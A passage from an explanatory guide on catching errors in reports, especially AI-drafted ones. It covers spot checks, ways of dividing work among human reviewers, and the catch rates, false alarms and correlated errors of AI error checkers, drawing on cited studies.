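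Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. By their classification, the explanation let people verify the answer in five of them, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. Twenty-one of the others showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but people also achieved it with only the AI's answer and confidence score. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public. Still, it makes sense that explanations help when they let people verify the answer, and this explains why a quoted passage can be more useful than a paragraph of reasoning. For example, a sentence from a trusted biography is enough to verify where Einstein was born.

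They also consider a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. They predict that showing people a route to the recommended exit won't help much, but that showing them the shortest routes to all three will. Reports that compare options have the same problem. If a report recommends one of three suppliers and gives sources only for that one, a reviewer can check every source and still not know whether the other two are worse.

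Kim and colleagues tested explanations and links separately. They gave 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, along with responses from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the responses were wrong. The table shows how often people chose the correct answer.

| Shown with Theta's answer | Correct when Theta was right | Correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 21.8% |
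| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links helped in both cases, but when Theta was wrong, adding an explanation removed most of the benefit. This is worrying for AI-written reports, which usually combine a fluent explanation with footnotes.

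Of the 308 participants, 189 also never clicked on a link. An organisation should therefore ask reviewers to copy out the supporting passage for each claim they approve, which they can't do without opening the source. When Theta gave a wrong answer, participants got 30.3% right if its explanation contradicted itself, as in the Brazil example, compared with 16.7% if the explanation was consistent.

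The evidence on marking uncertain passages is mixed. In one earlier experiment summarised in *PaperTrail* (2026), highlighting the AI's confidence helped people catch errors. In another, marking uncertainty word by word made people rely less on wrong answers, but it often slowed them down and didn't reliably improve their judgement of when to trust the AI. Fok and Weld's argument would predict this, because a mark shows where an error might be but gives the reader no way to test it. Reviewers can use such marks to choose extra claims to trace, but should not skip an important claim because it is unmarked.

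### Epistemic spot checks

Some people decide whether to trust a book or report by checking a few of its claims. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who blogs about the accuracy of non-fiction books, devised this technique and calls it an epistemic spot check. Checking every claim in a book takes too long, but checking a few helps a reader gauge whether the author's other claims are correct, according to LessWrong's *Epistemic Spot Check*.

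In *what comes after epistemic spot checks* (2019), Van Nostrand says that spot-checking assumes the sample is representative of the whole. She also shows how a quick check can go wrong. A simple search confirmed that the Roman emperor Valerian spent his last years as a Persian prisoner, but the claim that nobody built ships larger than Roman ones until the 15th century was harder to check than it looked. Searching for that claim makes it look confirmed, perhaps only because many pages repeat it. It is safer to search for the underlying facts, such as the sizes of the largest ships known from each century, than for the sentence in the report.

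Spot checks also tend to be small. Van Nostrand asked Martin Bernstoff to review several of Examine.com's reports on vitamins and supplements, but he had to stop after two shallow reviews because of his graduate studies. She published the results in *Review of Examine.com’s vitamin write-ups*, but called her conclusion tentative and asked readers to keep the limitations in mind. A reviewer who has checked only six claims should likewise say so.

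A spot check is better at showing that a report is bad than that it is good. If three of the ten sources checked are invented, that is reason enough to send the report back. Finding all ten citations sound is weaker evidence that the report is good, because the check may have missed every claim that the decision depends on.

With AI drafts, it is also riskier to assume that a citation that passes one kind of check will pass another. A human author who takes care over references has probably read them, so real references are some evidence that the claims are right too. GPT-5.4's links almost always worked, but more than half of its citations did not support the claim. A spot check of an AI draft should therefore put each sampled claim through all four tests, even if that means sampling fewer claims.

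## Dividing the work among several reviewers

A second reviewer adds only the errors that the first one missed. If two reviewers each find half of a report's errors and their misses are unrelated, the second finds half of the errors the first missed, so together they find 75%. If they tend to miss the same errors, together they find less than 75%.

If both reviewers have a catch rate of p and their misses have a correlation of ρ, together they find p + p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) of the errors. A correlation of 0 means their misses are unrelated, and 1 means they miss exactly the same errors. When p and ρ are both 0.5, they find 62.5% of the errors, so the second reviewer adds 12.5 percentage points instead of the 25 they would add if the misses were unrelated.

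Some correlation between reviewers' misses is unavoidable because some errors are hard for nearly everybody, as with Panko's groups. In the earlier example of 60 easy and 40 hard errors, each reviewer finds 46 on average. Two reviewers find 62 between them, even if they never speak to each other, compared with the 71 they would find if their misses were unrelated. This gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

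An organisation can address the other reasons that reviewers miss the same errors. Two accountants will probably both recalculate the totals and both accept a doubtful claim about batteries. Two people told to "check for accuracy" will probably both read the report in the usual way. If both start on page 1, both will be tired when they reach the last chapter. And a reviewer who opens a draft with 15 of a colleague's comments on the first chapter may assume that the chapter is finished.

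Two reviewers with different strengths can find more than 75% of the errors. For example, a report might have half of its errors in its figures and half in its arguments. If one reviewer finds 70% of the wrong figures and 30% of the bad arguments, and the other does the reverse, each finds half of the errors, but together they find 79%.

### One after another or side by side

In serial review, the second reviewer gets the report after the owner has corrected the errors the first one found. In parallel review, both start from the same draft and somebody merges their lists. Distributed Proofreaders' volunteers worked out that if the owner accepts every change either reviewer makes, a parallel round is equivalent to two serial rounds from the same starting text, plus the work of merging.

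If reviewers were equally alert in serial and parallel review, they would find the same number of errors either way. Serial review would then take less work, because nobody writes up the same error twice, and the second reviewer might also notice a bad correction. But the second reviewer in a series gets a cleaner text and may pay less attention to it. The volunteers thought that if boredom explained their falling catch rates, that would be a strong reason to use parallel rounds. In parallel review, the owner can also use the overlap between the reviewers' lists to help estimate how many errors both missed.

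Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, compared ways of organizing inspections on a commercial product while its developers were writing it. They randomly varied the number of reviewers in a team (one, two or four), whether one team or two inspected the code, and whether the code's author fixed the defects the first team found before the second team began. None of these changes significantly affected the share of defects found, but some combinations made inspections take much longer. Conditions vary on a live project, so the experiment could have missed small benefits. Still, its results are a reason to be wary of simply adding reviewers who all do the same thing.

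Medical researchers have compared the designs on a task closer to checking a report, copying results out of studies for a systematic review. Such a review gathers all the studies on a question by a method fixed in advance. In a pilot study, Buscemi and colleagues (2006) compared two ways of copying out the results. Either one reviewer extracted the data and a second verified them, or two reviewers extracted the data separately and then resolved their differences.

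Verification produced more errors than separate extraction (a relative difference of 21.7%) but took less time (a relative difference of 36.1%). For most outcomes, the two methods led to similar final estimates of how well the treatments worked. Separate extraction may therefore not be worth the extra time for every number, but it makes more sense for the figures that a decision depends on.

Before extracting any data, the researchers screen hundreds or thousands of abstracts to decide which studies are relevant. In a randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues (2020), volunteers made nearly 25,000 decisions on 2,000 abstracts. One person screening alone missed 13% of the relevant studies, and two people missed 3%, close to the figure of about 2% expected if their misses were unrelated. Their misses may have overlapped so little because each decision is short and the criteria are written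 down, so many of the misses are lapses of attention, which different people have at different moments.

The second screener also added false alarms. One person wrongly kept about 21% of the irrelevant abstracts, and two people kept 31%, because an abstract stayed in if either of them kept it. The extra false alarms are worth accepting in screening, where each one takes somebody a few minutes with a paper. They are usually worth accepting in a report too, as long as someone checks each flag before changing the text.

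### Giving each reviewer a different job

Software engineers have tested whether reviewers find more errors when each has a different job. Most of these experiments used requirements documents, which describe in words and tables what a program must do and so are more like reports than code is. The experiments compare three ways of reading. In ad hoc reading, each reviewer looks for any kind of error in their own way. In checklist reading, all reviewers work from the same list of questions. In scenario reading, each reviewer follows a different written procedure.

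Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) tested all three on 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers. Teams of three had two hours to read a specification of 24 or 31 pages and then held a meeting. The errors were already in the documents and had not been planted. In the scenario teams, one person looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

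Basili, Green and colleagues tried a related method on NASA developers in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*. Each developer read the document as someone who would have to use it. The "tester" wrote tests for each requirement, the "designer" sketched a design and the "user" wrote a user's manual. The developers worked alone, and the researchers then pooled the findings of every possible team of three. The table shows the average share of errors these teams found.

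| Readers and documents | Comparison method | Teams using it | Teams with assigned jobs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Ad hoc or checklist | 35% | 51% | Below 0.01 |
| Lucent professionals | Ad hoc or checklist | 21% | 38% | Below 0.01 |
| NASA pilot, general documents | Usual method | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.066 |
| NASA pilot, NASA documents | Usual method | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.434 |
| NASA second run, general documents | Usual method | 48.2% | 62.4% | 0.0007 |
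| NASA second run, NASA documents | Usual method | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.039 |

The teams with assigned jobs did better in every row, but the professionals' result is weaker than it looks. The 21% combines ad hoc teams, who found about 26% of the errors, with checklist teams, who found 16%. Each method's average also comes from just four team inspections, and the four scenario results ranged from 27% to 55%.

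The checklist's poor showing matters because most organisations would try a checklist first. This one contained questions such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?", which give a reviewer something to look for but no method for finding it. The scenarios turned some of these questions into procedures. They covered only about half of the errors that the checklist did, but in the student experiment, scenario readers found errors outside their scenarios about as often as the other reviewers did.

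In NASA's experiment, everybody used their usual method on the first day and the new one on the second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. On NASA's own documents, the change between the two runs was also far larger than the effect of the reading method. After the pilot, the researchers shortened these documents, added a practice session on them, and moved people from their desks to a classroom without telephone interruptions. Teams using their usual method found 30% of the errors in these documents in the pilot and 79% in the second run. On the general documents, which people also read in the classroom, the rate rose only from 44% to 48%, so the room probably mattered less than the shorter documents and the practice. The two runs involved different people and several things changed at once, but a manager with little time to design special procedures could start by giving reviewers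 a shorter document and some practice on a similar one.

NASA's figures don't support very well the theory that reviewers with different assigned perspectives find different errors. On the general documents in the second run, one person found 24.6% of the errors with the usual method and 32.1% with a perspective. A team of three found 1.96 times as many errors as one person when everyone used the usual method, and 1.94 times as many when everyone used a perspective. The teams with perspectives seem to have done better because each member found more errors, while their findings overlapped about as much as with the usual method.

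In *Are the perspectives really different?*, Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) tested the theory directly. They assigned each of 30 students one of the three perspectives and found no significant difference between the groups in which errors they caught or how many. According to their simulations, 30 people were enough to detect fairly small differences.

They also summarised eight earlier experiments that compared assigned jobs with ad hoc or checklist reading. Five found an advantage for assigned jobs, two didn't, and one found it on only one of two documents. Three experiments may have found weak or no effects because they took place in Europe, where readers knew less about cruise control, the subject of one of the documents. In another experiment, people with more detailed instructions took longer and reported fewer possible errors, so instructions can be too detailed.

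*What do we know about perspective-based reading?* (Ciolkowski, 2009) pooled the available experiments and found no clear benefit from the method. On requirements documents, teams using perspectives did better than ad hoc teams but worse than checklist teams. The paper also found strong signs of researcher bias, a good reason to discount the more favorable early results.

The evidence therefore supports giving reviewers a definite task, such as writing a test for each requirement, more than it supports asking them to imagine being different people. Reviewers' tasks may differ more when they check a report than they did in these experiments, where everyone had the same document and little else. If one reviewer opens the sources and another opens the spreadsheet, each has information the other lacks, so they should miss different errors. An organisation can test this prediction by counting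 how many of the same errors both reviewers find.

### Meetings or pooled lists

Many organisations send a draft round and then hold a meeting about it, expecting the discussion to turn up errors that nobody found alone. In Porter and Votta's experiment, the professionals' meetings turned up 5.0% of all the errors in the document for the first time, but the teams failed to record another 6.7% that one of their members had already found. The net loss of 1.7 percentage points is too small to distinguish from zero. The students' meetings gained 3.9% and lost 7.2%.

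Votta (1993) found similarly small gains from meetings in an earlier case study of industrial inspections, and two other replications in Regnell and colleagues' summary also found no net improvement. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may talk a reviewer out of reporting a real error, or that the reviewer may forget why a passage seemed wrong. Their meetings took place a day or two after the reading, but in practice the gap is often a week or two, which could make forgetting worse.

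Johnson and Tjahjono (1998) found that reviewers who met as a group detected about as many errors as reviewers whose separate lists were pooled, but reported fewer false alarms. It therefore makes sense to pool the written lists first and meet only to discuss the flags that reviewers disagree on, so that no error is lost because someone failed to mention it in the meeting.

### When one checker relies on another

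Hospitals often require a second nurse to check high-risk medicines. The evidence that this works is mixed. Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good quality. One of the three found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no difference, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule.

A second nurse can help. In a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, Douglass and colleagues (2018) planted two medication errors. Nurses checking alone noticed a wrong dose 9% of the time, while those who double-checked noticed it 33% of the time and so still missed two thirds of the wrong doses. Nurses checking alone noticed a wrong vial 54% of the time, compared with 100% for those who double-checked. The trial was too small to measure the benefit precisely.

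Results from ordinary wards are less encouraging. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of them, and a second nurse nearly always took part. But only about 1% of those checks were independent. In most of the others, the first nurse told the second what the answer should be, or the two worked it out together. These non-independent checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors.

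Voluntary double-checks by nurses were associated with fewer errors. Nurses may take a check more seriously when they choose to ask for it, but nurses who ask may also be more careful in general. A second signature shows that a colleague was present but gives little information about what the colleague did.

Even a real second check can make the first less careful. The first reviewer may skip a tedious footnote because a colleague will look at it later, and the colleague may skip it because somebody already has. Suppose two reviewers would each find 50% of the errors working alone. If their misses are independent and relying on each other lowers each reviewer's rate to 29%, together they find about 50%, no more than one of them would have found alone. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, a drop to 38% each is enough to cancel the benefit of the second reviewer.

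Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) saw this kind of reliance in an experiment on inspecting circuit boards. Half of the participants worked alone, and the others could see the marks of a robot that had already inspected each board. Late in the task, the robot missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of them, and people working after the robot found 3.3. The second group seemed to search for just as long, so they may have been searching less attentively.

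People are less likely to leave the work to others when somebody can see what each of them did. Williams, Harkins and Latané (1981) found that people shouted less loudly in a group than alone, except when they believed the researchers were measuring each person separately. This may not hold for checking reports, which is a very different task, but putting a reviewer's name beside each claim they approve takes little effort.

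### A worked assignment

Suppose the council's report on electric buses is 60 pages long, and 18 of its claims could change the decision. Three people will review it. Ana is a researcher, Ben is an accountant and Carmen manages a bus depot. Dev coordinates their work but doesn't review the report.

Before anyone opens the report, each reviewer spends half an hour writing down what it should cover. Dev then assigns each of the 18 claims to two reviewers, so that every pair shares six claims. Each reviewer traces 12 claims, which takes five hours at 25 minutes a claim. Each reviewer also has one job of their own.

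| Reviewer | Claims shared with a colleague | Own job | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | Traces 10 other claims, picked at random | About 9½ hours |
| Ben | 12 | Recalculates every total and compares the summary with the chapters | About 9½ hours |
| Carmen | 12 | Reads the whole report and writes out the argument for each conclusion | About 9½ hours |

Tracing 18 claims a second time takes seven and a half hours, which is enough time to trace 18 other claims once. If one person catches 60% of the errors by tracing, and the correlation between two people's results is 0.3, a second person raises the share caught to about 77%. Tracing a new claim raises the chance of catching an error in it from almost nothing to 60%, which is about three and a half times the gain. If the claims are equally likely to be wrong, a second check is therefore worthwhile only where an error would do more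 than three and a half times as much harm as one in an untraced claim. That is true of the claims about the grant and the savings, but probably not of those about the passengers' preferences.

Each reviewer works on a separate copy, because comments in a shared document would show which parts the others had already checked. Dev doesn't tell the reviewers who shares which claims or what the others' jobs are. If Carmen knew that Ben was recalculating the totals, she might stop noticing them. Dev also asks all three to record anything that looks wrong outside their assigned jobs. Dev has Ben start with the last chapter, since Carmen will probably be tired when she gets there.

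For each shared claim, the reviewers write "right", "wrong" or "couldn't verify", and copy out the passage that supports their verdict. They don't discuss the report until Dev has all three lists. Dev saves the original lists, then merges them into one table with a row for each possible error and the names of everybody who found it.

Dev should not drop a flag just because only one person raised it. Volunteers at Distributed Proofreaders considered accepting only the changes that both reviewers make, to reduce unnecessary changes. But if two reviewers each find half the errors and their misses are unrelated, they would both find only a quarter of them. Dev instead checks the evidence behind each flag. If Ana approved the 75% grant from last year's guidance and Carmen copied out the current page, which gives 40%, the dates show that Carmen's figure is the current one.

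If a source is ambiguous, Dev gives the claim and the source to the reviewer who hasn't traced it, without showing them the other two reviewers' verdicts. The three then meet for an hour to discuss missing topics and doubtful inferences, which they can't settle by checking a single source. They can dismiss a flag only by writing down why it is wrong. When a reviewer approves a shared claim and a colleague catches an error in it, Dev shows the error to the reviewer who missed it.

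## Using AI systems to find errors

An AI system can check reports in addition to drafting them. The user gives it the document, and it returns a list of comments that usually point to a passage and explain what is wrong with it. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to do this for code written by ChatGPT. General-purpose models can now do it for whole research papers.

An AI checker needs a high catch rate, but most of its flags should also be right. If it flagged every sentence, it would catch every error, but a person would still have to check the whole report.

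### Tests with planted errors

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, ten in each. He changed some statements and deleted others, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. He gave the papers to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and to two commercial review tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. The table shows eight of the results.

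| System | Month of test (2026) | Planted errors found, of 100 | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | June | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | June | 66 | 704 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | March | 60 | 421 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 59 | 310 |
| Refine.ink | June | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extended thinking | June | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 42 | 203 |
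| Reviewer3 | June | 30 | 125 |

Systems that made more comments generally found more errors. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning found 19 more errors than Claude Opus 4.8, but it also made 285 more comments, or 15 extra comments for each extra error. Opus 4.8 found fewer errors than the older Opus 4.6. Litvak warns that differences of a few errors mean little in a test this small.

All the systems together found 93 errors. Running the same general-purpose model three more times found nothing new. A person who rereads a report usually notices something they missed, but these models seem to find an error the first time or not at all. Changing the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary might have helped, but Litvak did not try it. Until someone tests this, a second system is a better use of money than a second run. Cost is rarely the obstacle, because GPT-5.5 cost about 30 US cents a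 paper. Refine.ink cost about $50 a paper, but of all the systems, it found the most errors that the best model had missed.

The seven errors that no system found were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about registering the study in advance and reporting every measure and exclusion. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked, which a careful reviewer would ask about.

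The 71% depends on the errors as well as the model. The models caught almost all the errors in Litvak's first set, so he made the errors harder to find. He only spot-checked the planted errors, and a few may not be real errors. His result therefore doesn't show that AI is more than twice as good at finding errors as the BMJ's reviewers, who found about 30% of major errors.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same top score on different papers. The best system found 71.6% of the errors planted in 24 papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. That system was GPT-5.5 running in OpenAIReview, an open-source tool from a University of Chicago lab. The tool splits a paper into passages, and the model compares each one with the surrounding text and a running summary of the definitions and claims so far.

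When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to review the whole paper at once, it found 59.8% of the errors. Claude Opus 4.7 found 54.3% without the tool and 68.1% with it. An organisation that pastes a 60-page report into a chatbot and asks for errors is therefore probably missing some that the same model could find by working through the report in sections.

GPT-5.5 with the tool found 85.2% of the flaws in experiments and 83.3% of the false claims, but only 47.3% of small changes to the mathematics, such as a different sign or number. Some of those changes may not have been real errors. The researchers checked 40 planted errors by hand and were sure that 33 were real, and many of the rest were changed numbers. Still, it is safer to recalculate a report's totals in a spreadsheet than to rely on a model to find a wrong one. The other scores may be too high, because an AI model wrote the errors and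 may have produced more of the kind that AI models can detect.

The detection rate was lower in an earlier test. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and planted 90 errors in copies of five papers they had helped write. The checker found 60.0% of the errors on average, ranging from 66.7% of the errors in mathematics to 53.8% of the wrong cross-references.

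These tests mostly measure what a model finds by reading the document, though it can also use facts from its training. Bianchi and colleagues' checker could not search the web, but it detected that a paper had described a dataset of about 0.3 million pairs as having 30 million. It must have learned the real size in training. Training helps with well-known facts, but probably not with a recent change such as the cut in the council's bus grant.

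Models newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 may well find more errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a test of real research tasks on which Opus 4.8 scores 10% and the newer GPT-6 Astra scores 65%, although the second figure comes from Astra's developer. Those tasks involve analysing data and running simulations, so the scores don't predict what share of a report's errors a model will find. An organisation that adopts a new model can estimate that share by planting 20 or 30 errors in an old report and counting how many the model finds.

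### How many flags are right

Litvak and Nguyen did not measure false alarms. The papers also had flaws that were not planted, so a comment that matched no planted error could still be correct, and nobody checked whether such comments were.

Bianchi and colleagues built a system that looks only for objective errors, such as wrong formulas and contradictions. A second model removes doubtful flags before anyone sees them. The researchers examined all 316 flags in 60 published papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. This rate may overstate the system's accuracy, because they were judging their own tool and had picked papers in which it had flagged at least one serious mistake.

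The checker was less good at telling which errors mattered. People rated 86 of the confirmed errors as substantive, but the checker had marked only 62 of those as substantive. An owner who read only the flags marked that way would have missed the other 24.

In a hospital study, a much smaller share of the flags were right. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-source Chinese model. In the first test, half of the 100 reports contained planted errors. Given six example reports, the model found 84.4% of the errors, and 91.5% of its flags were right. The researchers then ran it on 800 real reports. It flagged 207, and two senior radiologists agreed with 117 of those flags (56.5%). The test was retrospective, so no doctor relied on the flags, and the study doesn't report what share of the errors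 in the real reports the model found.

Flags are less likely to be right when errors are rarer, because there are fewer real errors to flag and more correct passages to flag by mistake. This explains only part of the fall, because the model also raised false alarms more often, with about 11 per 100 real reports compared with five per 100 in the test. If it had stayed at five, about 75% of its flags on the real reports would have been right. An organisation should measure false alarms on its own ordinary reports, because a test full of planted errors can make a checker look better than it is.

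Many of the false alarms were suggestions to add a minor finding to the report's conclusion, and the radiologists thought 17 of the 90 might improve the report. Omissions were also the most common real error that the model found. A radiology report has separate sections for findings and conclusions, so the model could detect when a finding was missing from the conclusions. Litvak's result looks like the opposite because nothing in his papers showed what he had deleted.

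*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon et al., 2026) makes the most thorough comparison between AI and human reviewers. In the study, 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could open the supplementary files and code and search the web. The table shows the average for each paper. A criticism is "fully useful" if it is correct, significant and backed by enough evidence.

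| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were fully useful |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best person but made fewer trivial points. The comparison of trivial points favours the AI reviewers, because the researchers limited each model to five criticisms per paper and set no limit for human reviewers. People would probably also make fewer trivial points if asked for only their best five. An owner can set the same limit, which may reduce trivial criticisms. The scientists traced most of the incorrect AI criticisms to models not knowing a subfield's conventions, losing track of material across long documents, or treating minor issues as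 serious.

Nguyen and colleagues collected 690 votes from ordinary users on OpenAIReview's comments, 407 positive and 283 negative. About 39% of the negative votes went to false alarms and 17% to trivial points, but 22% went to correct comments that the paper's author had dismissed. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments they saw, so the votes are weak evidence about the rest.

### What false alarms cost

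Somebody has to judge every possible error that an AI system flags. In Kim and colleagues' study, scientists spent 469 hours rating criticisms of papers in their own fields. They made 3,868 ratings (they rated some criticisms twice), which took about seven minutes each. Someone less familiar with the subject could take longer.

The table applies this to a report with 200 claims and a hypothetical checker that catches 60% of the wrong claims and flags 5% of the sound ones.

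| Wrong claims in the report | Errors flagged | False alarms | Flags that are right | Time judging all flags | Time spent on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24 | 8 | 75% | 3.7 hours | 56 minutes |
| 20 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 2.5 hours | 63 minutes |
| 4 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 20% | 1.4 hours | 69 minutes |

Checking false alarms takes about an hour whether the report is good or bad, because nearly all of the claims are sound in both cases. But the reviewer spends about 9 minutes judging flags for each error found in the worst report, and 36 minutes in the best one. A reviewer who sees four false alarms for every real error may also start dismissing flags without checking them, including those that mark real errors.

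An hour is a modest amount of time. Even at 25 minutes per flag, the time specialists took per claim when checking AI research reports, the nine false alarms in the middle row would take less than four hours, while tracing all 200 claims would take 83. The time needed rises quickly if the checker comments freely. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments on each of Litvak's papers, and judging that many at seven minutes each would take about six hours.

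False alarms do more harm when the reviewer accepts them. If the reviewer accepts three of the nine in the middle row, the owner corrects 12 errors and introduces three. This may well happen, given how readily clinicians accepted an AI's flags on medical notes. Even specialists can't always tell which flags are right. When two of Kim's scientists rated the same criticism, they disagreed 14% of the time about whether it was correct. The reviewer should therefore judge a flag by opening the source or redoing the calculation, and leave the text alone if neither settles it.

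Claims that the checker did not flag are less likely to be wrong than the average claim, but they still need attention. In the middle row, eight of the 179 unflagged claims (4.5%) are wrong, compared with 10% of all claims in the report.

### Errors that AI systems share

AI checkers tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how many of the remaining errors adding more checkers can find. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. This is close to asking whether a source supports a claim. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

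The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. According to a standard formula from survey statistics, *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* are equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 9/4.13, or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never bring the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

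All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Kohli calculates that they would have been wrong on about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of all the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

People disagree about many of the sentences in Kohli's test, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but newer ones won't necessarily be more independent, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree with each other more when they are wrong.

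Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In Kohli's study, pairs of models from the same company made only slightly more similar errors than pairs from different companies, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten other models were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, and that changing the model family or the prompt style did not remove the shared errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

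These results differ from Litvak's, where pooling the systems raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93, because the researchers combined the answers differently. Kohli took a majority vote, which discards an error that only one model flags, while Litvak counted an error as found if any system flagged it. Pooling flags helps even when the systems flag many of the same errors, but it also includes every system's false alarms.

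Pooling is still limited because the systems miss some of the same errors. Nguyen and colleagues' six models together found 83.3% of the planted errors. Based on their individual catch rates, they would have found over 99% if their misses had been unrelated. It makes sense to pool the flags from two or three systems and have a person judge them, but not to treat a claim as verified because every system approved it.

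An AI checker may also share mistakes with the model that wrote the report. For example, a model that learned last year's grant rate in training may write that the grant pays 75%, then approve that figure when asked to check it. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite research in which models favoured their own outputs, which is another reason to use a different model as the checker. However, that research concerns how models rate text, and the planted-error tests don't measure how many of their own errors models miss. Researchers could measure this by having two models each write several reports, asking specialists to find the errors, and then testing how many of them each model finds in both sets.

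Giving the checker the right documents is probably a better safeguard than choosing another company's model. Even the model that wrote the error might detect that 75% is wrong if given the current grant page.

### Whether the AI or the person should look first

An organisation can run the AI checker first and give its flags to the reviewer. Alternatively, the reviewer and the AI can check the same draft without seeing each other's findings, and somebody then compares the two lists and settles the differences. None of these studies compared the two approaches directly, so the evidence for each is indirect.

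If the AI checks a report first, the reviewer doesn't have to write up the errors it has already found, and people act on AI flags. On papers where OpenAIReview's users marked at least one comment as resolved, they marked half of the comments as resolved on average. But this is weak evidence that the flags helped, because users also marked as resolved 41% of the comments they disliked, apparently to get rid of them.

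The main argument for having the person check first is that people search less well after a machine has already searched. In the circuit-board experiment, people who could see the robot's marks found about a fifth fewer of the defects the robot had missed than people working alone did. A reviewer who sees 20 flags may likewise assume the unflagged passages are fine.

People and AI systems also notice different things, so it is worth having people form their own view of a report rather than only judge what the AI flags. Kim and colleagues estimate that three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the criticisms that human reviewers made, and that 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones no human reviewer made. In Nguyen's comparison, people wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as whether its idea was new. A comment of this kind on a policy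 report might be that it answers the wrong question, which a reviewer busy judging flags about footnotes could easily miss.

A rough calculation shows how the total number of errors found depends on how the reviewer uses the AI's flags. In the report with 20 wrong claims, the AI finds 12. Suppose the reviewer would find 40% of the errors working alone. If the reviewer and the AI miss errors independently, the reviewer finds 3.2 of the other eight, for a total of 15.2. If seeing the flags first lowers the reviewer's catch rate by a fifth, as it did with the circuit boards, the total is about 14.5. If the reviewer only judges the flags and doesn't read the rest of the report, the total is 12.

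So the order matters less than whether the reviewer still reads the report. Hiding the flags also adds little work, since the reviewer only has to write up about five errors that the AI also found. The stronger reason to hide them is that a busy reviewer who is given a list of flags may check only those.

When the two lists differ, nobody should assume that the longer one or the human one is right. In Kim and colleagues' study, scientists rated as correct 81.8% of the criticisms that only an AI had raised and 84.4% of those that a person had raised too. The AI-only criticisms were somewhat less likely to be highly significant. An owner who is short of time can therefore leave some of them until last, but should not discard them just because no human reviewer raised them.

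The order can also vary within one report. The AI can go first on mechanical checks, such as whether the summary agrees with the chapters, because a reviewer can confirm each flag in seconds. A person should judge the claims that the decision depends on before seeing the AI's findings.

In the council's review, Dev could run the AI checker on the same draft that Ana, Ben and Carmen review, give it the grant page and the supplier's quotation, and withhold its flags from the reviewers until all three have submitted their lists. He would then treat the flags as a fourth list and settle disagreements as before, without telling the reviewers which verdict came from the AI. The checker probably won't notice that the report leaves out chargers. Carmen is more likely to notice, because she runs a depot and would have to plug the buses in.

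## Estimating how many errors remain

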